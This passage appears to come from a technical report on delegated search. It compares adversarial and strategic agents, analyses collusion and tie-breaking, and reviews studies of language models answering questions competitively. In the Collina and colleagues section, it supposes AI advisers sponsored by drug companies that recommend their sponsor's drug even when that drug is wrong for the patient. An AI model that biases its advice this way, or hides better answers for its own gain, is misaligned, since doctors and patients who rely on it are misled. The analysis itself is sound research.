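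**The guarantee assumes that winning is never worse for an agent than losing.** Suppose the agency accepts only ambitious projects from groups E and F, but carrying one out would cost a group more than the grant is worth to it. Adversaries submit their ambitious projects anyway to stay in contention, and the agency gets 5.25 on average, but strategic groups submit nothing, so it gets nothing. Abdi and colleagues' rule for an agent who can propose several items depends on the same assumption. Search costs can cause a similar failure earlier, as in Bechtel and colleagues' instances where examining an element isn't worthwhile for the agent.

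**The agents don't collude.** Suppose group E's only working project is ambitious and group F's is modest. Adversaries submit both, and the agency gets 12. If the groups can make a private deal, E can submit nothing and share the benefits of F's grant, and the agency gets 4. Colluding groups act like a single agent who holds all the projects. If that agent always prefers a modest project, the agency averages 4.31 instead of the 5.31 it would get from adversaries. When groups collude, the agency can count only on the single-agent guarantee of one half, however many groups apply, and only if it sets its threshold to account for collusion.

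**The principal verifies outcomes.** Even with perfect verification, a false claim can leave the agency with nothing, as in the earlier example of the spiteful groups. Bechtel and Dughmi's model excludes such claims because a group with nothing to offer is indifferent about making one, and indifferent agents do what is better for the principal. If the agency catches only 99 false claims in 100 and doesn't punish those it catches, the group prefers to make one for the small chance of a grant. The guarantee would then have to allow for false claims, which the adversaries in the model never make.

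**The mechanism is deterministic.** Under a lottery, the constructed utilities can fail to make a group choose a bad proposal, because the principal can make that proposal's chance of winning as small as it likes. In the example with outcomes worth 1, 5 and 10, the agency could announce that it will fund a winning project worth 1 only one time in a hundred. Proposing a 1 would then be worth at most 1/800 to a group, less than the 1/256 it can expect from a 5 that can win. A strategic group would switch to the 5, but an adversary would not, so a limit proved for adversaries does not carry over to lotteries with strategic agents.

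Random tie-breaking can also undermine the guarantee. In the earlier example, two groups each have projects worth 5 and 9, and the agency breaks ties with a coin toss. If both groups are adversaries, they can both propose 9, since a 5 would lose to the other's 9. They can also both propose 5, since each then wins half the time. An analyst who noticed only the first outcome would promise the agency 9, although strategic groups might give it 5.

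If there is only one round, an agent gains nothing by withholding its only acceptable outcome. If there are several rounds and the principal revises its rule after seeing earlier proposals, the agent can benefit from withholding, because a principal who sees few good proposals may lower its standards. *Regret Analysis of Repeated Delegated Choice*, by Hajiaghayi, Mahdavi and colleagues, studies a principal who deals repeatedly with the same self-interested agent and announces which outcomes are acceptable. An adversary who treats each round separately always proposes something that could win, so it can be more useful to the principal than a patient strategic agent.

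### Does competition explain the gain from more agents?

Adversaries don't compete to improve their chances, yet the principal's guaranteed share still approaches the first-best as their number grows. Bechtel and Dughmi therefore conclude from their two lemmas that the improvement is, as they put it again in their 2025 abstract, "largely not due to direct competition among agents". They suggest that it comes from the larger pool of acceptable options. Hajiaghayi and colleagues instead attribute the advantage of several agents mainly to the competitive tension between them.

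A larger pool also doesn't fully explain why the principal's share of the first-best rises, because it raises the first-best as well as what the principal receives. The guarantee grows with the number of agents even when the principal deals out a fixed pool of elements at random. An agent can hide an excellent outcome only behind a mediocre one of its own. With more agents, each holds a smaller part of the pool and is less likely to have a mediocre outcome to offer instead.

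Hajiaghayi and colleagues also compare hiring one agent with hiring several while keeping the total number of solutions fixed. A principal with $100 to spend on an online labour market can pay one worker to find ten solutions or five workers to find two each. If all the workers have the same tastes, then for any mechanism the principal could use with the one worker, there is a mechanism for the five that does at least as well.

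The proof keeps the same acceptable set. One of the five workers now has the solution that the lone worker would have proposed. That worker will propose something else only to improve its chance of winning, which requires a solution that is better for the principal. The principal therefore receives the lone worker's solution or a better one. This result doesn't depend on competition, although competition can add to the gain. It would hold even if the workers ignored each other and each proposed its favourite acceptable solution.

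The projects of groups C and D show both effects. Suppose the agency accepts any working project.

| Who holds the four projects | Agency's average |
|---|---|
| One merged group, which proposes its favourite | 5.81 |
| Two groups that each propose their favourite | 7.06 |
| Two groups that respond to each other, in equilibrium | 7.65 |

Dividing the projects adds 1.25, and competition adds another 0.58. This is consistent with the worst-case result, which shows that competition would add nothing for some preferences, so the agency can't include a gain from competition in a guarantee that has to hold for all preferences. The worst-case result gives no estimate of how much competition adds for the preferences real groups have.

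*ALIGN* (2026) applies delegated search to language models answering the same question. It also explains the gain without appealing to rivalry, since more submissions give the principal more chances of a good answer. It replaces the assumption that the agents' utilities are independent of the principal's with a positive correlation, because the models and the principal are all working on the same problem. If the correlation is strong enough, an agent has little reason to hide a good answer. The paper predicts adversarial behaviour when the correlation is negative, which is also the case the geometric utilities describe.

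### What the principal knows

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from different assumptions about what the principal and the agents know. In one example, there are 100 outcomes with values uniform between 0 and 1, and the agents dislike whatever the principal likes. The first-best is 0.990. The principal either accepts anything or, if it knows the distribution, accepts only outcomes worth at least 0.95.

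| Agents | Principal accepts anything | Principal accepts 0.95 or more |
|---|---|---|
| One adversary with all 100 outcomes | 0.010 | 0.954 |
| Two adversaries with 50 each | 0.029 | 0.966 |
| Two strategic agents with 50 each, who see each other's results | At least 0.971 | At least 0.968 |

If the principal accepts anything, dividing the outcomes between two adversaries barely helps, while competition between informed agents achieves almost the first-best. If the principal can set a sensible threshold, it gets 0.954 even with a single adversary, so competition can add little.

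Bechtel and Dughmi assume that the principal knows the distributions, and look for the share the principal can secure regardless of what the agents want. The results that most clearly support Hajiaghayi and colleagues are about a principal who doesn't know the distributions and agents who see each other's outcomes. In that setting, the competing agents set the standard instead of the principal.

Even Hajiaghayi and colleagues' guarantee doesn't depend on competition when the principal knows the distributions. They write that similar levels of skill spark "a fire in the competitive tension" between agents, but their proof that a suitable threshold brings the principal close to the first-best counts only the threshold multiplied by the probability that at least one agent reaches it. Adversaries would give the principal at least that much. For the 100 uniform outcomes, this calculation guarantees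 0.945. The formula in the paper gives 0.9999, which must be an algebraic slip, since it is higher than the first-best.

Competition is also unreliable if neither side is well informed, as the bad equilibrium with 50 elements per agent showed. Hajiaghayi and colleagues conclude that the gain from competition shrinks sharply when agents with opposed interests can't see each other's outcomes. So an agency that can't estimate the projects' quality and fears that applicants' interests oppose its own has a strong reason to let applicants see each other's results before they submit.

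## One problem solved under each assumption

The two-outcome instance from Bechtel and Dughmi is small enough to solve completely under both assumptions. It has two agents with two elements each, and each element is worth 10 to the principal with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise. Bechtel and Dughmi use the instance to show a limit on what any mechanism can guarantee, and they give formulas for the first two of the three mechanisms below. The agents' payoffs, the third mechanism's results and all the numbers were calculated for this report.

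All four elements are low with probability 0.9⁴ = 0.6561. A principal who could see everything would then take 1, and would otherwise take 10. The first-best is

10 × 0.3439 + 1 × 0.6561 = 4.095.

An agent gets y_H from winning with a high outcome and y_L from winning with a low one. These payoffs are positive and the same for both agents. Neither agent sees the other's results. If the agents' best proposals are worth the same to the principal, agent 1 wins.

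- Mechanism A accepts only high outcomes.
- Mechanism B accepts high outcomes from anyone, and also a low outcome from one named element of agent 1. A funding agency might use such a rule by telling one research group that it will fund a particular routine project if nobody offers anything better.
- Mechanism C accepts everything.

### Against adversarial agents

Under mechanism A, an agent can win only with a high outcome, so it proposes one whenever it has one. The principal gets 10 × 0.3439 = 3.439.

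Under mechanism B, agent 1's named element is low 90 per cent of the time. An adversarial agent 1 then proposes that low outcome even if its other element is high, because the low outcome still wins when agent 2 has nothing high. The principal gets 1 if the named element is low and both of agent 2's elements are low, which has probability 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. Otherwise it gets 10, so its average is

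10 × 0.271 + 1 × 0.729 = 3.439.

The averages are equal because B's advantage and disadvantage cancel. When all four elements are low, which has probability 0.6561, B yields 1 and A yields nothing. When the only high outcome is in agent 1's other element, which has probability 0.0729, A yields 10 and B yields 1. B's expected gain over A in the first case, 0.6561 × 1, equals its expected loss in the second, 0.0729 × 9. But A is riskier, because it leaves the principal with nothing about two thirds of the time, while B always yields at least 1. A risk-averse principal would therefore choose B even against adversaries.

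Under mechanism C, agent 1 proposes a low outcome unless both of its elements are high. Agent 2 can't do the same. Agent 1 always proposes something and wins ties, so a low proposal from agent 2 never wins, and agent 2 has to propose a high outcome whenever it has one. The principal gets 1 with probability 0.99 × 0.81 = 0.8019, for an average of

10 × 0.1981 + 1 × 0.8019 = 2.783.

Adversaries must keep some chance of winning. Without this constraint, agent 2 would hide its high outcomes too, and the result would be only 1.179.

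Mechanism C does worse only because it accepts low outcomes from both of agent 1's elements. If the principal refused them from just one of the two and accepted everything else, it would get 3.439 again. Bechtel and Dughmi's argument shows that no single-proposal mechanism does better than A and B, so the most the principal can get from adversaries here is 3.439, or 84 per cent of the first-best.

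### With strategic agents

Agent 2 behaves as before. Under A and B it can win only with a high outcome, and under C its low proposals still lose every tie. The equilibrium is easy to find because agent 1 can predict agent 2's behavior without guessing its preferences.

Agent 1 has a real choice only when it holds both a high outcome and an acceptable low one. The high outcome is certain to win, since nothing is worth more and agent 1 wins ties, so proposing it is worth y_H. The low outcome wins only if both of agent 2's elements are low, which has probability 0.9² = 0.81, so proposing it is worth 0.81 × y_L. Agent 1 therefore proposes the high outcome exactly when

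y_H ≥ 0.81 × y_L.

If the two sides are equal, agent 1 is indifferent and does what the principal prefers.

When this condition holds, the principal learns of every high outcome, and if there are none, both B and C give it a low one. The principal therefore gets the full first-best. When the condition fails, agent 1 behaves just like an adversary.

| Mechanism | Adversarial agents | Strategic agents, y_H below 0.81 × y_L | Strategic agents, y_H at least 0.81 × y_L |
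|---|---|---|---|
| A: high outcomes only | 3.439 | 3.439 | 3.439 |
| B: also one low outcome from agent 1 | 3.439 | 3.439 | 4.095 |
| C: everything | 2.783 | 2.783 | 4.095 |

If y_L is 1, raising y_H from 0.80 to 0.81 crosses the cut-off and adds 0.656 to the principal's expected utility under mechanism B and 1.312 under C. Changes in y_H that don't cross the cut-off have no effect. The gain under B comes from one case, where the named element is low, agent 1's other element is high and agent 2 has nothing high. This case has probability 0.0729, and the principal then gets 10 instead of 1, so the gain is 0.0729 × 9 = 0.656. The gain is twice as large under C because either of agent 1's elements can be the hidden high one.

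Agents whose interests oppose the principal's can therefore still give it the first-best. If y_H is 0.9 and y_L is 1, agent 1 would rather win with a low outcome, but it proposes a high one in case agent 2 proposes a high one too. If agent 1 could see agent 2's results, it would no longer need that precaution. It would propose a low outcome whenever it preferred one and could win with it, so the cut-off would rise to 1 under both B and C. Letting agents see each other's results never helps the principal in this instance, and it makes the principal worse off by 0.656 or 1.312 when y_H is between 0.81 and 1 times y_L.

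The geometric utilities from the previous section pass this test easily. P is 0.81 here, so y_L is 0.405 and y_H is 0.405² = 0.164, which makes the ratio y_H/y_L 0.405. Agent 1 expects 0.81 × 0.405 = 0.328 from a low proposal and 0.164 from a high one, so it hides the high outcome. Because the ratio is half the cut-off, a much weaker preference for the low outcome would have had the same effect.

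### Choosing among the mechanisms

An analyst who used only the adversarial model would correctly reject mechanism C, which is worse than B if agent 1's payoffs are below the cut-off and no better if they are above it.

The same analyst would have no reason to prefer B to A, since both yield 3.439. But B is never worse on average, whatever the agents' payoffs, and is better by 0.656 whenever y_H is at least 0.81 × y_L. B therefore dominates A, as Börgers, Li and Wang (2024) use the term in *Undominated Mechanisms*, because it performs at least as well in every plausible scenario and strictly better in at least one. They regard being dominated as a compelling reason to reject a mechanism, because the argument doesn't depend on how likely any scenario is.

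Worst-case analysis often leaves such ties. One of Börgers and colleagues' examples is an auction with two bidders, whose values are each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 but may be correlated in any way. Earlier work had found that, among standard auctions in which honest bidding is a dominant strategy, a second-price auction with a random reserve price guarantees the most revenue. Börgers and colleagues change only what happens when both bidders have the same value. If both values are 0.3, the original auction sells the item 40 per cent of the time, for an average revenue of 0.12. The modified auction sells it 80 per cent of the time at the same price, for an average of 0.24, and the bidders still have no reason to lie. Revenue is never lower for any pair of values.

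*Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (Kambhampati, 2026) breaks these ties with an ordered list of beliefs. The designer ranks mechanisms by the first belief, which covers only worst cases, and uses the next belief only to separate mechanisms that are still tied. Here, the first belief could be that y_H is certainly below 0.81 × y_L, which leaves A and B tied. If a later belief gives the other case any probability, B ranks higher. Kambhampati calls a mechanism perfectly robust if it is optimal for some such list that eventually covers every case. Mechanism A is optimal in the worst case but is not perfectly robust.

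These refinements matter only when the worst cases are exactly equal. They are equal here because a high outcome is worth 10 and has probability 1/10. If a high outcome were worth 11 instead, the worst cases would differ and the refinements would not matter.

| Mechanism | y_H below 0.81 × y_L | y_H at least 0.81 × y_L |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.783 | 3.783 |
| B | 3.710 | 4.439 |

Now neither mechanism dominates the other, and a principal who looks at the worst case first must choose A. This choice gives up a possible gain of 0.656 to avoid a possible loss of 0.073. If the principal thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that agent 1 is above the cut-off, B has the higher expected value. The principal therefore needs only a rough idea of agent 1's preferences to choose, because agent 2's don't affect the comparison.

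With a more precise estimate, the principal could do better than B even when agent 1 is below the cut-off. If high outcomes are again worth 10 and the principal knows that y_H is 0.405 times y_L, it can announce that if the low outcome from the named element wins, it will toss a coin to decide whether to accept it. A low proposal is then worth only 0.405 × y_L to agent 1, which is no more than y_H, so agent 1 proposes its high outcomes. The principal averages 3.439 + ½ × 0.6561 = 3.767. But if agent 1 is an adversary, or if y_H is even slightly less than 0.405 times y_L, the principal gets only 3.07, less than either A or B would give.

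### Who should win ties

The tie-breaking order affects strategic agents' incentives, and mechanism B shows how this can change what the principal receives. Bechtel and Dughmi, however, write that the order "ultimately does not affect the principal's utility".

Suppose agent 2 wins ties instead. A high outcome from agent 1 now loses to a high outcome from agent 2, so it wins with probability 0.81, the same as a low one. Agent 1 therefore proposes it only if y_H is at least y_L, and the cut-off rises from 0.81 to 1. If y_H is 0.9 times y_L, the new tie-breaking rule reduces the principal's average from 4.095 to 3.439. This loss does not appear in the adversarial model, where B yields 3.439 under either order.

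The principal should therefore break ties in favour of the agent whose low outcome it is willing to accept. In Bechtel and Dughmi's definition, the tie-breaking order ranks elements rather than agents, so intermediate cases are possible. If agent 1's other element ranks between agent 2's two elements, a high outcome from it wins 90 per cent of the time and the cut-off is 0.81/0.9 = 0.9.

Under mechanism C, breaking ties in favor of agent 2 only swaps the agents' roles, and the cut-off stays at 0.81. B can now do worse than C. If y_H is between 0.81y_L and y_L, C yields the first-best, while B yields 3.439.

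Tossing a coin to break ties can weaken competition, as Hajiaghayi and colleagues warn, and it does so under mechanism C when the agents strongly prefer low outcomes. Agent 2 can now win with a low proposal, so both agents hide their high outcomes and the principal gets 1.179.

But the coin also makes low proposals less attractive to agent 1, which no longer wins every tie. If agent 2 proposes high outcomes whenever it can, a high proposal from agent 1 wins with probability 0.905 and a low one with probability 0.405, so agent 1 proposes the high outcome if y_H is at least 0.448 times y_L. If agent 2 instead proposes low outcomes whenever it can, the probabilities are 0.995 and 0.495, and the cut-off rises to 0.497. If y_H/y_L is between these cut-offs, the agents may settle on either pattern, and the principal may get 4.095 or 1.179.

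| Who wins ties | Cut-off for y_H/y_L under B | Cut-off for y_H/y_L under C | C against adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 2.783 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 0.81 | 2.783 |
| Coin toss | 0.895 | 0.448 to 0.497 | 1.179 |

For a principal committed to mechanism C, the coin is therefore risky, because its effect depends on the agents' preferences. It raises the principal's average from 2.783 to 4.095 if y_H is 0.6 times y_L, but lowers it to 1.179 if y_H is 0.4 times y_L.

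## Estimating what competition adds when interests partly agree

In the previous section's example, mechanism C yielded 2.783 under the adversarial model, but agents whose interests were close enough to the principal's would have yielded the first-best of 4.095. To estimate the difference, an analyst needs a measure of partial agreement and evidence of how agents with partly shared interests behave.

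### Putting a number on agreement

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, measure how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's. Doubling every utility or adding a constant doesn't change anyone's preferences, so they first rescale both utility functions to remove such differences. They then take the distance between the two:

alignment = 1 − ½ × ‖rescaled principal's utility − rescaled agent's utility‖.

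Identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences score 0. The definition allows several ways of rescaling utilities and measuring distance. With the most familiar ones (subtracting the mean and using Euclidean distance), the score is 1 − √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two utilities. Uncorrelated preferences (ρ = 0) then score about 0.29.

Group C from the earlier grant call gets 3 from its modest project, 2 from its ambitious one and nothing if it loses. The agency gets 6, 10 and 0 from the same outcomes. If the analyst weights the three outcomes equally, the correlation is 0.74 and the alignment is 0.64. If the analyst leaves out the outcome where C loses, the preferences are exactly opposite and the alignment is 0. Both alignment figures are correct, because C and the agency agree that a working project is better than none but disagree about which project is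 better. Sourbut and colleagues recommend giving every outcome some weight.

A high alignment score does not guarantee a good result for the principal, and a small change in the score can matter a lot. Raising agent 1's payoff from 0.80 to 0.81 increased the agent's alignment only from 0.458 to 0.462, but added 0.656 to the principal's utility under mechanism B.

Sourbut and colleagues measure capability separately, by scoring an agent's reply on a scale from 0 for its worst possible reply to 1 for its best. If group C could expect 2 from its ambitious project, 1.5 from its modest one and 0 from submitting nothing, choosing the modest one would give it a capability of 0.75. This distinguishes an agent that hides a good project out of self-interest from one that has misjudged its chances.

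Their setting has many principals, each with its own agent, which creates a further problem. In one example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a coastal road. Each car gets 6 from the motorway and 2 from the coastal road, but if both choose the same road, each loses 3 on the motorway or 2 on the coastal road. Both cars take the motorway and get 3 each, although they would average 4 on different roads. Even if each car's payoffs match its passenger's exactly, the passengers do worse than they could. With a single principal, this conflict between principals disappears, and the analyst can apply the individual measure to each agent in turn.

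### Several language models answering one question

*ALIGN* tests delegation on mathematics questions. Three small language models (Mistral, Zephyr and Phi) each generate a set of candidate answers and submit one. A fourth model, the principal, ranks the submissions. An agent's utility from an answer is the share of its samples that produced that answer. The agent's payoff is this share multiplied by a score for the submission's rank, from +1 for first to −1 for last. Over 20 rounds, a program adjusts how often each agent submits each candidate.

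In delegated search, losers get zero, but here a losing agent can get less than zero. An answer that appeared in 12 of 16 samples earns 0.75 in first place and −0.75 in last place. One that appeared in 4 of 16 earns 0.25 or −0.25. An agent that expects to come last therefore does better by submitting the answer it is less sure of.

The theory rests on three assumptions. An agent never submits an answer if it has another that is at least as good for both sides and better for one of them. All agents generate the same number of candidates from the same distribution. The correlation between the principal's utility and each agent's is not negative. The paper includes this last assumption to exclude adversarial behaviour.

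An agent can still hide an answer when its utility correlates positively with the principal's. Suppose group C's ambitious project were worth only 1 to the group. The correlation with the agency's utility would still be 0.43, but C would propose the modest project and hide the ambitious one unless it faced strong competition. The proof uses a stronger condition than the paper states, namely that an answer worth more to the principal also tends to be worth more to the agent at every level.

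The measured correlations are inconclusive. They average between 0.16 and 0.51, depending on the agent and dataset, and are positive on 66 to 93 per cent of questions. Group C's 0.43 would fall well within that range of averages.

The main theorem states that the principal does at least as well with several similar agents as with one. This follows from Hajiaghayi and colleagues' comparison of one worker with five. The theorem doesn't show how large the gain is or that there is always a gain, although the paper describes the improvement as strict.

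A second part extends the independent-utility theorem to positively correlated utilities, but the approximation is again too loose to predict what agents will do. With three agents, each may forgo up to 1.35 in utility on a scale from −1 to 1.

The paper also argues that the agents' average behaviour over many rounds approaches a Nash equilibrium. The proof treats the average payoff over the rounds as the payoff from the average behaviour, but these can differ. If two agents each earn 1 when their choices match, and they alternate together between two options, they earn 1 every round. If each instead chose independently at random with the same frequencies, they would match only half the time. The experiments therefore need not show equilibrium behaviour.

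### More answers or better incentives?

The experiments use three datasets: math competition problems (MATH), school word problems (GSM8K) and the same word problems with larger numbers (GSM-Hard). The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | MATH | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over 16 sampled answers | 13.2 | 62.8 | 24.1 |
| Best agent before feedback | 30.4 | 60.2 | 23.9 |
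| Best agent after feedback | 32.6 | 60.1 | 24.4 |
| rStar, simplified | 33.0 | 57.1 | 22.8 |
| Full delegation method | 34.8 | 64.3 | 24.6 |

On MATH, most of the improvement over the majority vote comes before the principal gives any feedback. The agents find their candidates with a tree search, which explores many partial solutions and is probably the main reason for the jump from 13.2 to 30.4. The search also takes a lot of compute. On GSM8K, the three agents together make about 275 model calls per question, compared with 16 samples for the majority vote.

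Comparing each agent's accuracy before and after feedback comes closest to isolating the effect of incentives. Across the three agents and three datasets, accuracy rises by an average of about 0.7 percentage points. The largest gain is 2.2 points, for Mistral on MATH, while Zephyr's accuracy falls by 0.1 points on GSM8K. In a second run with a different principal, the accuracy of Falcon, a weaker agent, falls from 18.7 to 16.1 per cent on MATH. The paper gives no margins of error, and a change of 0.6 points on GSM8K is only about eight questions.

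The rest of the gain comes from choosing among several submissions. On GSM8K, the full method scores 4.2 points more than the best agent after feedback, although that agent did not improve. On GSM-Hard, choosing adds only 0.2 points.

*ALIGN* includes a control in which all three agents are copies of Mistral that differ only in how randomly they sample. On MATH, the copies improve by an average of 0.8 points, and the full method reaches 34.4 per cent, 0.2 points above the best copy. This shows that the method doesn't need different models. The paper also concludes that the gains don't come from the number of candidates, but the control doesn't test this, because no single agent gets as many candidates as the three have together.

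The experiments can't fully separate the effect of incentives from the effect of extra answers. That would require a run in which the same principal ranks the agents' first submissions and gives no feedback. In the simplified version of rStar, an earlier method, the principal also checks and scores the agents' answers, but with a different scoring procedure. Even without rivals, an agent might also improve because it learns from feedback what the principal likes. Another run could test this by giving one agent the same feedback without making it compete.

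Feedback from payoffs changes only how the program chooses among the language models' answers, and the models stay the same. In the published algorithm, the rank of the submitted answer changes the scores of all the agent's candidates in proportion to how often the agent generated each one. A good rank therefore favours the agent's most common answers, even if a rare answer earned it. This response to competition is much cruder than the one in the strategic model.

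### Opposite biases can cancel

The interests of a principal and a group of agents can also agree when no single agent is well aligned. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) study agents who advise a principal, who then decides what to do. Each agent cares about the decision, whether or not the principal follows its advice.

Their condition is that some weighted average of the agents' utilities stays close to the principal's. For every action a and every state of the world s,

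|w₁U₁(a, s) + … + wₖUₖ(a, s) + c − u(a, s)| ≤ ε.

Here u is the principal's utility, Uᵢ is agent i's, and c is a constant. The weights wᵢ can't be negative and must add up to 1. The error ε is zero when the average matches the principal's utility exactly.

The leading example is a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose two companies each make one drug, and exactly one of the two drugs suits each patient. The doctor gets a payoff of 10 from prescribing the right drug and 4 from prescribing the wrong one. Each company shares the doctor's concern for the patient, but gains an extra 4 when she prescribes its own drug and loses 4 when she prescribes its rival's.

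| Prescription | Doctor | Company 1 | Company 2 | Average of the companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug 1, right for the patient | 10 | 14 | 6 | 10 |
| Drug 1, wrong | 4 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Drug 2, right | 10 | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Drug 2, wrong | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |

The doctor cannot trust either company, since each prefers its own drug even when that drug is wrong for the patient. But the average of their utilities matches the doctor's utility in every row. If company 2's bias were only 2, weights of one third and two thirds would cancel the biases instead.

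Suppose drug 1 is right for 60 per cent of patients, and the doctor tries both models and uses whichever serves her better. If both models always recommend drug 1, the doctor gets 7.6 on average, company 1 gets 11.6 and company 2 gets 3.6. Company 2 can raise its average to 9.2 by offering a model that always recommends the right drug, because the doctor then switches to it.

The same reasoning rules out every equilibrium in which the doctor gets less than 10. The companies' utilities always add up to twice the doctor's, so with honest advice they get 20 between them. If the doctor gets less than 10, the companies get less than 20, and at least one gets less than it would with honest advice. That company gains by offering an honest model.

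Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium of this kind of game, the principal gets at least what a perfectly aligned adviser would give it, minus 2ε. The guarantee also holds when the principal consults all the agents before each decision, provided that one aligned adviser could show it the best action.

### When all the agents share one bias

Now suppose company 1 sponsors both models. Any weighted average of the two utilities is company 1's utility, which is 4 too high when the doctor prescribes drug 1 and 4 too low when she prescribes drug 2. Adding a constant can't reduce both errors, so ε is 4. The guarantee falls to 10 − 8 = 2, which is useless because the doctor can get 7.6 without advice by always prescribing drug 1.

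Competition doesn't help either. If both models always recommend drug 1, their sponsor gets 11.6, the most it can get, so it has no reason to change them. Adding a hundred more models with the same bias would make no difference. The doctor is effectively dealing with one misaligned adviser. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) looks for bounds on the share of utility that a principal can keep in that case.

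Opposite biases do not guarantee that competition helps if the agents ignore each other. Collina and colleagues give the example of a judge who gets 2 from a correct verdict and 1 from a wrong one. The defendant is guilty with probability two thirds. A prosecutor prefers convictions, a defence lawyer prefers acquittals, and their utilities add up to the judge's. If each plans as though the judge had no other source of information, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway, and the defence lawyer makes half of the guilty defendants indistinguishable from the innocent ones. The judge then averages 5/3, the same as from convicting everyone.

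This is not an equilibrium once the prosecutor takes the defence into account. Revealing the truth would raise the prosecutor's utility from 2/3 to 4/3, and the judge would get 2. The example isolates the effect of incentives better than the language-model experiments do, because the judge has two sources in both cases.

### Why this does not rescue an ordinary grant call

The cancellation result depends on agents caring about the decision even when the principal follows someone else's advice. In delegated search, the losers get zero whichever project wins, so if the agency funds one of group C's projects, the other groups' utilities can't offset C's bias. The weighted average can then match the agency's utility only if C's preferences match the agency's. The same is true of every other group, so the condition requires each agent to be aligned individually. Opposite biases could still help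 if, for example, the groups cared which field of research received the money.

The agents must also have information in common. In the drug example, either company can offer the honest advice that the other withholds, but a research group can't submit a project that only its rival has found. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) allows agents to have different information, but its guarantee covers only what all the relevant agents know. In delegated search, where the elements are independent, each agent's findings give no information about another's, so there is no shared information for the guarantee to cover.

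That paper is mainly about a market with many users. If providers can tailor their models to each user, a version of the weighted-average condition protects every user in every equilibrium. If each provider must offer the same model to everyone, that guarantee may fail. Suppose provider 1 gets 1/3 when the first user chooses correctly and 2/3 when the second user takes no action, and provider 2 has the same payoffs with the users swapped. A public model that informs both users gives each provider 1/3, while one that informs neither gives each 2/3, so both providers reveal nothing.

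### Testing the weighted-average condition

Collina and colleagues first test whether a combination of misaligned models can come close to a person's preferences. In one experiment, they ask a language model to judge 1,000 ethical scenarios and treat its scores as the user's utility. They then reword the instructions in 100 ways to produce 100 imperfect agents. The best weighted combination has a mean squared error about 52 per cent lower than that of the best single agent. In a similar experiment on films, with average human ratings as the user's utility, the error is 71 per cent lower.

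These figures measure the average error on a set of cases, while ε is the largest error over all actions and states, so a combination can fit well on average and still be badly wrong about one action that the agents want to promote. Collina and colleagues point out that the proof needs the condition only for outcomes that can arise in equilibrium or under ideal advice, but an analyst would still have to identify those outcomes.

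The films experiment also shows why the weights matter, since a simple average of the 100 agents does worse than the best single agent. If the agents' errors were independent and centred on the user's true preferences, a simple average would approach those preferences as the number of agents grew. The result suggests that the agents share some errors, as one might expect when they are all the same model with reworded instructions. Even with independent errors, many agents may be needed. With ten actions and ten states, Collina and colleagues' formula requires 415 agents to keep ε below 0.1, on a utility scale from 0 to 1, with 95 per cent probability.

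A second set of experiments computes equilibria for up to six agents from small tables of utilities. The user's utility never falls below the theoretical bound and is usually above it. Adding agents tends to raise the user's utility in the worst equilibrium, often with a large increase from the second agent. The simulated agents choose their advice by exact calculation, so the experiments test the theory's predictions, not whether real AI providers would compete this way.

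## Checking repeated delegation, where adversarial guarantees can fail

The guarantees in the earlier sections are for a principal who delegates once. Many principals delegate the same kind of job repeatedly and choose whom to use next based on how earlier jobs turned out. *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) showed that algorithms for making this choice can leave the principal with nothing when the agents are strategic, even if the algorithms have guarantees that hold against adversaries.

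### Bandit problems and regret

The algorithms come from the study of multi-armed bandit problems, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). In each of T rounds, a gambler plays one of several machines and sees only what that machine pays. Trying a new machine may waste a round, but a gambler who stays with a familiar one may miss a better one.

Regret is the amount the best single machine would have paid over all the rounds, minus what the gambler collected. If one machine would have paid 50 over 100 rounds and another 70, a gambler who collected 62 has a regret of 8. An algorithm has low regret if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

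EXP3, a standard algorithm, picks machines at random but increasingly favours those that have paid well. Its regret is low even if an adversary sets the payments. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) gives the bound for k machines and T rounds as √(7kT ln k), which is about 312 for two machines and 10,000 rounds.

### Agents who decide what to pay

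Braverman and colleagues replace the machines with strategic agents, or "strategic arms". Each round, the principal picks one agent, which receives a reward v between 0 and 1, passes an amount w of its choice to the principal, and keeps v − w. The other agents get nothing. The principal sees w but never v, like a client who sees only the return an investment manager hands over. The agents know the principal's algorithm and the distributions of each other's rewards.

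Suppose there are two agents, every job is worth 1 to whoever does it, and each agent can see what the other pays. Both follow the same strategy:

- Pass on nothing as long as the other agent has never passed on anything.
- Once the other agent has passed on any positive amount, pass on everything from then on.

If the principal uses EXP3 for 10,000 rounds, it sees only zeros and keeps picking each agent half the time, so each agent earns about 5,000.

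Suppose agent 1 tries to win more work by passing on 0.1 per job, and agent 2 responds by passing on 1. Each time the principal picks agent 1 after that, agent 1 keeps 0.9 and the principal gets 0.9 less than it would have from agent 2, so whatever agent 1 keeps adds the same amount to the principal's regret. Since the expected regret is at most 312, agent 1 can expect to keep at most 312 after agent 2 responds, plus at most 1 from the job on which it first deviated.

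| What the agents do | Agent 1 earns | Agent 2 earns | Principal gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass on nothing | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Agent 1 passes on 0.1 from its first job and agent 2 retaliates | At most 313 | About 1 | At least 9,680 |
| Both pass on everything | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |

An agent can gain by deviating only near the end. With 400 rounds left, it can expect another 200 from cooperating and perhaps as much as 313 from deviating. It can never gain more than 313 by deviating. More generally, Braverman and colleagues prove that if an algorithm's expected regret is at most δ, there is an instance in which the principal gets zero and no agent can gain more than δ + 1 by deviating. The agents' strategies form an approximate Nash equilibrium, because the possible gain becomes negligible relative to the number of rounds, T, as T grows.

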